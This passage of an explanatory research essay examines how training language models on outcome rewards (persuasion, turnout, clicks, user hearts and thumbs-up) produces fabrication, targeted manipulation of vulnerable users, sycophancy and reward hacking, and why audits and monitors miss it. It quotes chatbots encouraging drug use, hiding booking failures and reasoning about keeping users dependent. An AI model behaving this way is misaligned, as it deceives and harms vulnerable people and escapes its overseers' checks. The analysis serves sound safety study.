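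Coercion fell further than distortion. Part of the reason may be that the penalty depends only on whether a strategy appears, not on how often. A speaker loses 0.3 for its first fabrication and nothing more for the next five, so fabricating less doesn't reduce the penalty unless it stops altogether. Penalizing each invented claim would fix this, but it would rely more heavily on the auditor's ability to count them.

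The auditor that set the penalty also measured the result, so some of the measured improvement could be misconduct that the auditor no longer catches. The doctoral students' check offers some reassurance because it included penalized speakers, although only halfway through their training.

The campaign could add English rules to the prompt without reading any Hmong, but rules were the weakest remedy. The penalty needs something that can read every training message and compare it with the facts.

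### Sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts

El and Zou used a milder form of training, on messages closer to what a campaign might send. Their speakers wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. In all three tasks, the researchers instructed the speakers to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing. For the audience, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini played 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who each chose between two messages.

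The researchers compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the speaker to imitate winning messages, as described earlier. Text feedback also trains the speaker to predict each listener's comments on the two messages. These comments may identify the sentence that made one pitch better, which a vote alone cannot do. A principal could train the speaker on the comments without reading them.

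The table shows how often the trained speaker beat the untrained one, followed by the share of its messages that a checking model flagged as misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the others).

| Task and speaker | Flagged before training | Rejection fine-tuning: wins, flagged | Text feedback: wins, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 50.1%, 1.43% | 50.5%, 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 56.3%, 2.41% | 55.9%, 2.60% |
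| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 52.4%, 6.97% | 53.0%, 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 54.2%, 6.41% | 54.9%, 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 55.4%, 3.97% | 57.5%, 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 52.8%, 6.64% | 52.4%, 5.53% |

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look tidier than it is by pairing some results from different models or training methods. In the version on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, El and Zou pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, and the deception figure comes from Llama with text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning alone gave a 6.3-point gain in sales with a 5.7% rise in deception. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The social media figures come from the same model and method, but the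 188.6% increase in disinformation is a rise from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%.

The test for disinformation is also narrower than its name suggests, since it flags only numbers and quantitative claims that aren't in the source. When an article about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, reported at least 78 deaths and one trained speaker wrote that 80 people had died, the test was right to flag the change. But it would also flag a correct statistic taken from another source, and it would miss an invented endorsement that contained no number. People who checked 20 messages for each test mostly agreed with the checking model. Their agreement supports the model's reading of the test question but doesn't show whether that question was the right one to ask.

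Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell with both training methods, even though the audience liked the posts better. Llama started with by far the highest rate, so the rate may have had more room to fall. Alternatively, the audience may have preferred posts with fewer numbers.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, education, income and similar traits. The trained speakers again beat the untrained ones in every task. But 7 of the 20 measures of misconduct fell, compared with 2 with the original audience, and disinformation in elections didn't change on average. Misrepresentation in sales rose in all eight combinations of audience, speaker and method, but in four of them the rise was smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the check.

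Populist language, such as "take back" or "the system is broken", also rose in all eight cases, and by more than that variation. With the original audience and rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's share rose from 26.7% to 30.0%. The most consistent effect of training on votes was a change of tone, which a fact-checker would have no reason to flag.

### When the listeners are people

The best evidence on human listeners comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments with nearly 77,000 UK adults. Choosing each reply by its predicted effect added 2.32 points of persuasion on the Llama models, but also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. This loss of accuracy is real but small compared with the courtroom results.

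The loss of accuracy was larger where persuasion was strongest. The researchers estimated the effects of a campaign that combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training. It would move opinion by 15.9 points, against 9.4 in the average condition. Each conversation would contain 22.1 checkable claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, against an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9. Nearly half of the increase comes from making more claims, since 22.1 claims at the 16.0% error rate would include about 3.5 inaccurate ones.

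The falsehoods may be a by-product of making more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed one large Llama model to use fabricated information, and this did not make it more persuasive (the estimate was 0.73 points lower, which could easily be chance). Across all their conditions, they found no link between inaccurate claims and persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 points, so it was a weak test of how persuasive determined lying could be.

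In the courtroom, false information was associated with larger shifts. This might be because a prosecutor with fifteen pieces of evidence runs out of true facts, while a speaker arguing about housing policy can always find another. It might also be because the Old Bailey juror had been assured that everything was true. A campaign's messages about a local dispute may be closer to the courtroom, because there are few facts and voters can't easily check them.

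*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also found that persuasion depended on the number of claims. The researchers told their models to argue with information but did not train them to persuade. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. When the researchers limited a model to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so the inaccurate ones seem to have helped too.

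The same study measured donations, which are closer to the rewards a principal might use. People who had talked to the AI gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, and people who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more than the control group. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

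Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had a model argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The model was allowed to lie, and it could move belief substantially in either direction. The true side had no consistent advantage, although arguing against the theory produced more large changes of mind. Telling the model to use only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote conspiracies.

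That instruction worked far better than the request for honesty did in the courtroom, most likely because nobody had trained these models on belief change. The instruction also had a drawback for a campaign, since a speaker restricted to accurate claims is much worse at arguing for something false.

Studies differ on which kind of training makes a model more persuasive. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained a Llama model first on conspiracy websites, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments, favoring the one that had changed more minds. They showed the resulting texts to 835 people. Training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy stage alone, and the pairs added only 0.03. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, by contrast, imitation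 was the method that added little.

The pairs came from an existing set of arguments, so the model couldn't try out new messages and learn from the response, as a speaker does in reinforcement learning. The experiment also can't establish how much persuasion training would add to an ordinary model, because it relied on the conspiracy stage. The researchers needed that stage because their model still declined to write more persuasively, even after a procedure meant to remove refusals. A model's refusal to take part is one safeguard that works even when the trainer can't read the model's words, but here some further training was enough to remove it.

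Covert persuasion has been much less effective than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

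The covert chatbot was deceptive even if every sentence it wrote was true, because it hid its aim. In this case deception had a smaller effect than openness, which would also make it much harder to train on. With the usual 80% power and 5% significance, detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations takes about 13,600 people per group, and detecting one of 0.36 takes about 120.

But the researchers argue that survey experiments overstate the danger because chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the persuasion measured in studies hasn't shown up in the real world. A campaign that texts strangers also has to get them to take part in a conversation. If most of them never reply, its speaker will get little reward for a long, well-informed argument, and training may favor whatever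 works in the first line.

### What a principal would know from the score

In the courtroom setting, a principal who saw only the belief shift would have seen it rise to 0.86 and taken that as success. The only warning sign was the size of the effect. The juror's final belief averaged 96%, so it must have ended above 50% in at least 92% of trials, even though the juror was told to resist all but overwhelming proof. A principal who knew that many of the cases were weak might have questioned where such proof came from.

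Choosing between versions by belief shift would have made matters worse, because the penalized speakers persuaded less and the principal would have discarded them. Similarly, in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, supervised fine-tuning barely changed persuasion but raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points. A campaign looking only at opinion shifts would have dropped fine-tuning and kept the reward model, which made the speaker less accurate.

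A flat score doesn't rule out an increase in false claims either. Qwen's sales pitches won 50.1% of comparisons after rejection fine-tuning, so a seller would have concluded that training had done nothing and would have had no reason to check the pitches. But the number of flagged pitches rose from about 9 to about 15 in 1,024. These counts are small, and some of the increase may be noise.

Asking the listeners may not tell the principal whether the speaker made false claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, people rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and their ratings had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). People's sense of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Hmong voters could therefore report high satisfaction in a survey even if the speaker had invented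 fines.

Someone who reads no Hmong can still see that the messages have grown longer and contain more digits. The speakers that made the most claims also tended to be less accurate, so these changes would be a good reason to find a translator. Checking length and digits wouldn't catch a short threat to tell the neighbors.

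## Harm to a few listeners that averages hide

If the speaker can tell listeners apart, a low average rate of false claims can hide a small group who get much worse messages. Suppose the Hmong campaign starts each prompt with a line from its voter file, giving the voter's age, household and last reply. The speaker might learn to send polling hours to most people and the invented fine to elderly voters who live alone, because the fine frightens them into voting. If they make up 2% of 50,000 recipients, 1,000 people get the threat. If it doubles their turnout from 30% to 60%, overall turnout rises by only 0.6 points, which would look to the campaign like the effect of a slightly better reminder.

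### Why the majority doesn't protect the minority

If the speaker had to send everyone the same text, a threat that worked on 2% of voters and put off the other 98% would score badly, and training would make it rarer. A speaker that can recognize the 2% doesn't face that trade-off. Its average reward is

$$R = 0.98\, r_{\text{most}}(m) + 0.02\, r_{\text{few}}(m')$$

where *m* is the message it sends to most voters and *m′* the message it sends to the few. It can change *m′* without affecting the first term, so the best *m′* is whatever works best on the few. The 0.02 doesn't change which message that is, although training may take longer to find it with fewer examples.

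A KL penalty has the same weakness, because the penalty for changing *m′* also has a weight of only 2% in the average. Raising the probability of a false message from 10% to 100% adds 2.3 nats for each voter affected, but the average over all voters is only 0.046 nats if the speaker does this with 2% of them and treats the rest as before.

The majority gives exploitable listeners some protection when the speaker is unsure who it is talking to. Let *p* be the probability that a listener is exploitable, given everything in the prompt. Let *g* be the reward gained by sending the harmful message to an exploitable listener, and *l* the reward lost by sending it to anyone else. Sending the message raises expected reward when *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*l*. If *g* and *l* are equal, *p* has to be above 50%. When half of all listeners are exploitable, any clue that is more common among them than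 among other people is enough to pass that threshold. When only 2% are, the clue has to be more than 49 times as common among them.

### Chatbots trained on simulated users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training finds such a split. They built four settings:

- In the therapy setting, a user describes a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft.
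- In the booking setting, a user wants a flight, a hotel, a restaurant table or an event ticket. The booking tool always fails, and only the chatbot can see the error.
- In the advice setting, a user is unsure about doing something risky for the first time, such as smoking.
- In the politics setting, a user asks about a political topic in a way that reveals an opinion.

The main speaker was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. A second model predicted how the user would rate each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as if the user had given a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as if the user had given a thumbs-down. They then trained the speaker with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes replies marked thumbs-up more likely and replies marked thumbs-down less likely. They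 repeated this with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising, then examined the version with the highest ratings because a company would probably choose that one.

At first, every simulated user was exploitable, and harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her she was "just borrowing against your future winnings". In the booking setting, when a booking failed, the chatbot said it had gone through, questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. In the advice setting, it left out the risks, and in the politics setting, it agreed with even the most extreme views. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

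The researchers then mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Exploitable users gave high ratings to replies that approved of their harmful plans, and the others gave high ratings to replies that discouraged such plans. Notes in each prompt described the user as gullible or dependent on the chatbot if exploitable, and as independent otherwise.

Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harm when talking to them and to behave appropriately with almost everyone else. For example, the researchers gave it the same message twice, from a chef who had been shouting at his staff and his wife, and changed only whether he was described as independent or gullible. The chatbot praised the independent chef for admitting the harm his anger did, but told the gullible one that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

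### How strong a clue the speaker needs

A note that calls the user gullible is a very strong clue, so Williams and colleagues also tried weaker ones. In one version, the only clue was that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the notes about gullibility. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the original model more careful.

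In another version, both kinds of user opened with the same message, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

But half of the users in these follow-up tests were exploitable. If the chatbot sorted people that poorly when only 2% were exploitable, about 93% of the people it singled out would be ordinary users, who would give it lower ratings. The experiments therefore show that a speaker can target a rare group with an obvious label or a common group with faint clues, but not that it can find a rare group from faint clues. A longer conversation would give it more clues, though.

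The Hmong campaign's voter file is more like the obvious label. Without the file in the prompt, the speaker couldn't target voters in a single text message, but their replies would give the speaker new clues.

### What standard tests missed

Williams and colleagues used public tests to check the trained chatbots for sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with the user) and toxic language. One sycophancy test adds the user's guess to a quiz question and measures whether the model's answer changes. In the other, the user asks for feedback on a poem, an argument or a math solution and mentions liking or disliking it. The toxicity test has the model finish incomplete sentences.

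Training often made little difference to the scores, even when every user was exploitable. When 2% of users in the therapy setting were exploitable, the chatbot scored the same as the original model. The test prompts contained no notes about a gullible user, so nothing in them set off the harmful behavior. The behavior did carry over to new topics, however, and a chatbot trained only in the advice setting also lied about bookings.

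The researchers then mixed in ordinary safety data, which consists of examples of harmless and harmful answers. Even when this data made up 75% of the training data, harm in the therapy setting hardly fell. The sycophancy and toxicity scores did improve, so a principal relying on them would have thought the problem was getting better.

### Vetoes that changed the form of the harm

A veto was somewhat more effective. Before each round of training, GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed those it judged harmful. The researchers tried a simple instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Harm often fell, but no version worked best in every case.

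In the booking setting, the veto stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. When one user wanted tickets to a film festival, it suggested that reading subtitles for several films might be tiring and that a shorter film would be a better start. The vetoing model could see the booking errors, and its instructions explained that hiding them was deceptive, but it still let many of these replies through. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll compared the process to whack-a-mole because the reward for misleading users remained after each fix.

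The problem was different in the therapy and politics settings, where the veto removed most of the clearly harmful conversations but the chatbot still learned to produce them. It had trained only on borderline replies that passed the veto, and apparently generalized from those to worse ones. The same could happen in a campaign whose translator deletes every threat before training, if the remaining messages include milder pressure that gets good results.

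### The reasons the chatbot gave

Williams and colleagues also had a chatbot write out its reasoning before each reply, though they had trained it without any written reasoning. In that training, 10% of the users were exploitable. The researchers repeatedly asked the chatbot in the prompt to explain why it wanted what it wanted.

One user, Pedro, had gone three days without methamphetamine and was afraid he would lose his job because of exhaustion. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, the chatbot wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". It planned to leave out the drug's harms and then told him to take the drug. When the notes described him as willing to examine his addiction, its reasoning covered the danger of relapse, and it suggested exercise or meditation.

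The chatbot reasoned this explicitly about keeping a user dependent less often than it justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, the chatbot read in the notes that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took the drug, yet it advised against taking it in only one of 20 attempts. When someone posing as an outside observer asked why it gave similar people opposite advice, it usually refused to continue or defended tailoring its advice to the person.

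The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", where RL stands for reinforcement learning. They caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer. The prompt also required the chatbot to give a motive, so it may have made one up. A campaign whose speaker reasons in English and writes in Hmong could check the English reasoning. It would sometimes find an explicit plan to exploit a voter, but more often a caring explanation that is easy to believe without reading the message.

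### How many conversations a translator has to read

If a share *q* of conversations is harmful, a translator who reads *n* conversations chosen at random will find at least one harmful one with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This assumes she recognizes every harmful conversation she reads.

| Conversations read | 2% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |
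| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

If 2% of conversations are bad, reading 100 is a reasonable check, although there is still a 13% chance of finding none of them. Finding a couple might not worry the people running the campaign much either, unless someone notices that both went to elderly people living alone. If the rate is 0.1%, which is still 50 people out of 50,000 recipients, a 95% chance of finding even one bad conversation requires reading about 3,000. At five minutes each, that takes 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work.

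Groups this small exist among real users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The signs of psychosis or mania appeared in about 0.01% of messages. A random sample of 3,000 messages would have about a 26% chance of including at least one such message, and someone would still have to judge whether ChatGPT had answered it well.

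OpenAI therefore tests its models on difficult conversations as well as ordinary ones. On one set of more than 1,000 conversations related to mental health, an updated GPT-5 gave the desired kind of response 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. The company chose these cases because models tend to fail on them, so the 27% is a poor estimate of the previous version's performance in typical use. But a principal can build such a test only if it already knows which listeners are at risk.

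### When the translator can't see who the listener is

Some messages are harmful only because of who receives them. Most people would read the true statement "Public records show who voted" as a dull fact, but a refugee who fled a government that kept lists of its enemies might read it as a threat. If the speaker learns to send it mainly to such people, a translator who sees only the text has no reason to object.

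In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much safety ratings change when the rater knows about the user. They collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another model rate its safety on a seven-point scale. The rating model gave the advice about 5 (safe) when it knew nothing about the user, but gave the same answers about 3 (somewhat unsafe) when it saw the profile of a highly vulnerable user. For users with low vulnerability, the ratings stayed the same or rose slightly.

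Kempermann and colleagues didn't check the ratings against human experts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But the same thing happened by accident in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Their harm-rating model often didn't rate encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful unless its input also showed that the user was gullible.

Failing to recognize harmful conversations has the same effect on an audit as having fewer of them. Suppose 2% of conversations are harmful but the translator can recognize only a quarter of those from the words. Her chance of finding at least one when she reads 100 conversations is 39%, compared with 87% if she could recognize them all. If she can recognize only one in twenty, her chance is 10%, the same as if 0.1% of conversations were harmful and she could recognize them all. If the harm never shows in the words, reading more conversations doesn't help.

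Showing a reviewer the whole conversation helps, but the context she needs may be in a different one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look harmless until someone connects them to signs of distress in an earlier chat. Even with the relevant text, the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI in 2025 agreed with one another just 71% to 77% of the time.

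### What evidence from real users adds

The main objection to Williams and colleagues' experiment is that they built the vulnerability in. They told the rating model that exploitable users wanted approval for harmful plans, so approval predictably earned high ratings. They also concede that some details were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. The experiment tests whether a speaker will find and selectively exploit people who reward harmful replies, but it doesn't measure how many such people there are.

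*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that such listeners exist. The study used a privacy-preserving tool to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from December 2025. About 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of a severely vulnerable user, and problems were more common when users were more vulnerable.

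The overall average also hid large differences between topics. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so it pulled the average down.

In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and seemed to regret it. People who don't realize that a chatbot has misled them may therefore look like its most satisfied users, so a principal could still be misled after breaking the ratings down by type of listener.

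Sharma and colleagues don't show that training on ratings caused any of this. Vulnerable users ask different questions, often seek agreement, and might have rated a more careful reply just as highly. The researchers also used Claude models to classify the conversations, and two of the four work at Anthropic. In another test, they generated several replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful answers, then used one of Anthropic's reward models to choose among them. This didn't change the number of harmful replies much. But Anthropic had trained that reward model to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so it wasn't an outcome-only reward.

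The models in the 2024 experiment are also small and old by current standards. A newer model might be more reluctant to encourage drug use, but it might also be better at inferring who is vulnerable from a few sentences. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tested nine widely used chatbots with simulated users and found that risky replies were still common. The risk depended on the user's particular vulnerability and what they wanted from the conversation, and it usually built up over several turns. The study only partly answers the objection that the 2024 models are outdated, because it tested finished products and didn't train them on users' reactions.

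## When the measure rises and the goal does not

A campaign that trains a model on turnout might want Hmong citizens to vote willingly and know what they are voting on. It measures turnout from public records and trains the model using a reward model's prediction of turnout as the reward. Training raises the prediction, but it may not raise turnout or bring the campaign closer to its goal. Raising the reward in ways that don't serve the goal is called *reward hacking*.

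When a message is chosen for its high predicted effect, the prediction tends to be too optimistic. Suppose the real effects of the speaker's messages on turnout have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the reward model's errors have the same standard deviation, and the two are independent and normally distributed. The speaker writes 16 messages and the campaign sends the one with the highest prediction. On average, its predicted effect will be 5 points above the mean, but its real effect will be only 2.5 points above. The message was chosen partly because the reward model overrated it. Training repeatedly favors overrated messages, and it also leads the speaker to write messages unlike any the reward model learned from, where the errors may be larger.

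The campaign can discover this shortfall without reading Hmong, by sending the message and waiting for the turnout figures. But it cannot learn from turnout data whether people voted willingly. Meta and OpenAI have both had these problems with products used by the public, even though their staff could read what the models wrote.

### Clicks in place of purchases

Meta's Text Generation tool suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. The advertiser can select or edit the suggestions and run up to five versions of an ad, and Meta's delivery system favors the ones that perform best. Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write suggestions that would get more clicks.

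They acknowledge that the true goal is usually purchases, and that they used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a steady signal. If one click in 20 leads to a purchase, detecting a given percentage improvement in purchases takes about 20 times as many views as detecting it in clicks. Other principals will often face the same choice, because the outcomes closest to the goal tend to be rare or slow to arrive.

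Meta trained the reward model on data from an older tool that let advertisers test several human-written texts with the same image, title and audience. The data contained about 7 million pairs of English texts, and each text had at least 2,000 views. In each pair, the text with the higher click rate counted as the better one. On new pairs, the reward model picked the better text about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

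That is less bad than it sounds, because the click rates are noisy. If one text has a true click rate of 3.3% and another 3.1%, and each gets 2,000 views, the better text will come out ahead only about 64% of the time, so even a perfect predictor would often pick the text with the lower recorded rate. Still, a reward model this weak makes plenty of errors that a speaker can exploit.

Meta found one of these problems early. The model tended to write longer and longer text, so the researchers added a charge for length to the usual KL penalty:

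$$r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\;-\;\alpha\cdot\text{length}(y)$$

Here α is the cost of each additional token. The Hmong campaign could do the same, since counting tokens doesn't require understanding them.

After enough training, the reward model's score was still rising but the text was becoming irrelevant or repetitive. To choose which version to keep, the researchers used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgments, which required people who could read the ads. The second reward model can catch errors that come from the first one's sample of ads. But both models predict clicks, so neither can detect text that gets clicks but no sales.

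Meta then ran a ten-week test in early 2024 with 34,849 US advertisers. About half got AdLlama, and the rest got a model that had only learned to imitate well-written ads. Click rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1% (p = 0.03). So training on the reward model's predictions produced more real clicks.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which gave Meta's delivery system more to choose from and may explain part of this result. A comparison between advertisers can't separate that effect from the effect of better wording.

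Jiang and colleagues call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they report clicks, not sales. An ad with 10,000 views gets 310 clicks at a click rate of 3.1% and 330 at 3.3%. If the 20 extra people leave without buying anything, an advertiser who pays by the click pays about 6% more for the same sales. Some of the 20 probably do buy something, but the advertiser can't tell how many from the click rate.

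Neither the paper nor its supplement measures whether the ads were true. The supplement mentions hallucination only when describing the examples used to train the earlier imitation models, and says the machine-written examples had more of it than the human-written ones. If AdLlama exaggerated more than the imitation model did, the published results would not show it.

The advertisers provided some protection because no text ran until one of them selected it. A bookshop owner would notice an invented half-price sale, but she also wants clicks and might let a milder exaggeration stand. The reward did not depend on these choices, and the researchers suggest that a future version could weight predicted clicks by the chance that an advertiser will select the text. This would make the suggestions more useful, but it would also train the speaker to get its text approved by the only person checking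 it.

In the Hmong campaign, the speaker's messages would go straight to voters, with nobody to screen them as Meta's advertisers did. Meta's results are therefore a poor guide to how many bad messages would reach voters.

### Hearts and farewells

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar project with Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Users can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which they do for about one reply in 1,000. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs-up because hearts correlated more strongly with whether new users were still active in their second week. That correlation is weak support for training on hearts, because enthusiastic users may both give more hearts and come back more often. If so, getting users to give more hearts wouldn't make them more likely to return.

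The reward model learned from a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. The researchers checked it against live tests of ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts, and they concluded that Meta could use it to block updates that users would like less. But Meta had not trained any of those versions directly on hearts, and the correlation may not hold once a model is trained to raise the score.

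For the main experiment, they trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on three reward models at once. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts, depending on the version. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
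|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. On a fixed set of prompts, the reward model's average score had risen by 18% and 33%, both within the margin of error of the live results. The comparison is rough, because hearts were about 100 times as common in the reward model's training data as in real use. But it suggests that the predictions stayed fairly accurate even after training, and that the main problem was the difference between getting hearts and being a good chatbot.

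The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their replies. When a user said they were having a bad day, the original model ended by asking what was on their mind, while the trained model said tough times are temporary and ended with a list of resources.

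The speaker also began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving. One user who typed gibberish several times in a row got a farewell each time. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this association, and the speaker learned to produce the farewells.

These farewells were the most obvious sign of reward hacking, but they can't explain much of the increase in hearts. In the most heavily trained version, an additional 2% or so of replies contained "bye". Even if those replies got hearts at twice the usual rate, total hearts would rise by only about 2%, and they rose by 28%. Most of the increase probably came from the change in tone, so Meta could have removed every unnecessary goodbye and still had a chatbot that users liked more even though it was less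 helpful.

Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the training maintained helpfulness and safety, but their figures show losses in both. The reward model for heart reactions sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them. It was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones.

The other two reward models, both trained on the judgments of people who had read the replies, probably limited the damage. A principal that can't read the output would have only the hearts, so the damage might well be greater than it was for Meta, and the principal would have no helpfulness score to detect it with.

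Meta's staff learned what had changed by reading replies, with some help from a classifier that rates how positive a text is. Han and colleagues complain that this approach doesn't scale and misses finer changes. Once staff had noticed the farewells, they could easily count them. The people running the Hmong campaign could also count words, and might see that one had become four times as common, but they wouldn't know whether it meant "goodbye" or "fine".

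### The update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

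The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to ChatGPT's memory, and more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer a model that agrees with them. OpenAI gives no figures for how much the ratings contributed, so its account is weaker evidence about cause than Meta's experiment, which changed only the weight on hearts.

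Before the release, results on OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's tone and style felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that a new version had to pass. It released the update despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

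The trial with users was a poor check on the training because it relied partly on the same ratings. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. Such a trial can show that the speaker has learned to get good ratings, but not whether good ratings still go with good answers. The Hmong campaign would make the same mistake if it trained a speaker on turnout and then tested it by measuring turnout.

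OpenAI's staff monitored use of the new version over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version the next day. User feedback helped alert them to the problem, even though users' own ratings had probably made it worse. A complaint made after two days of use can contain information that a thumbs-up given seconds after reading a reply does not.

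OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A principal who can't read the model's words could address this by also measuring later outcomes. For example, the campaign could count how many voters block its number after the election. But later outcomes take longer to observe and are often rarer, which is why Meta chose clicks over purchases.

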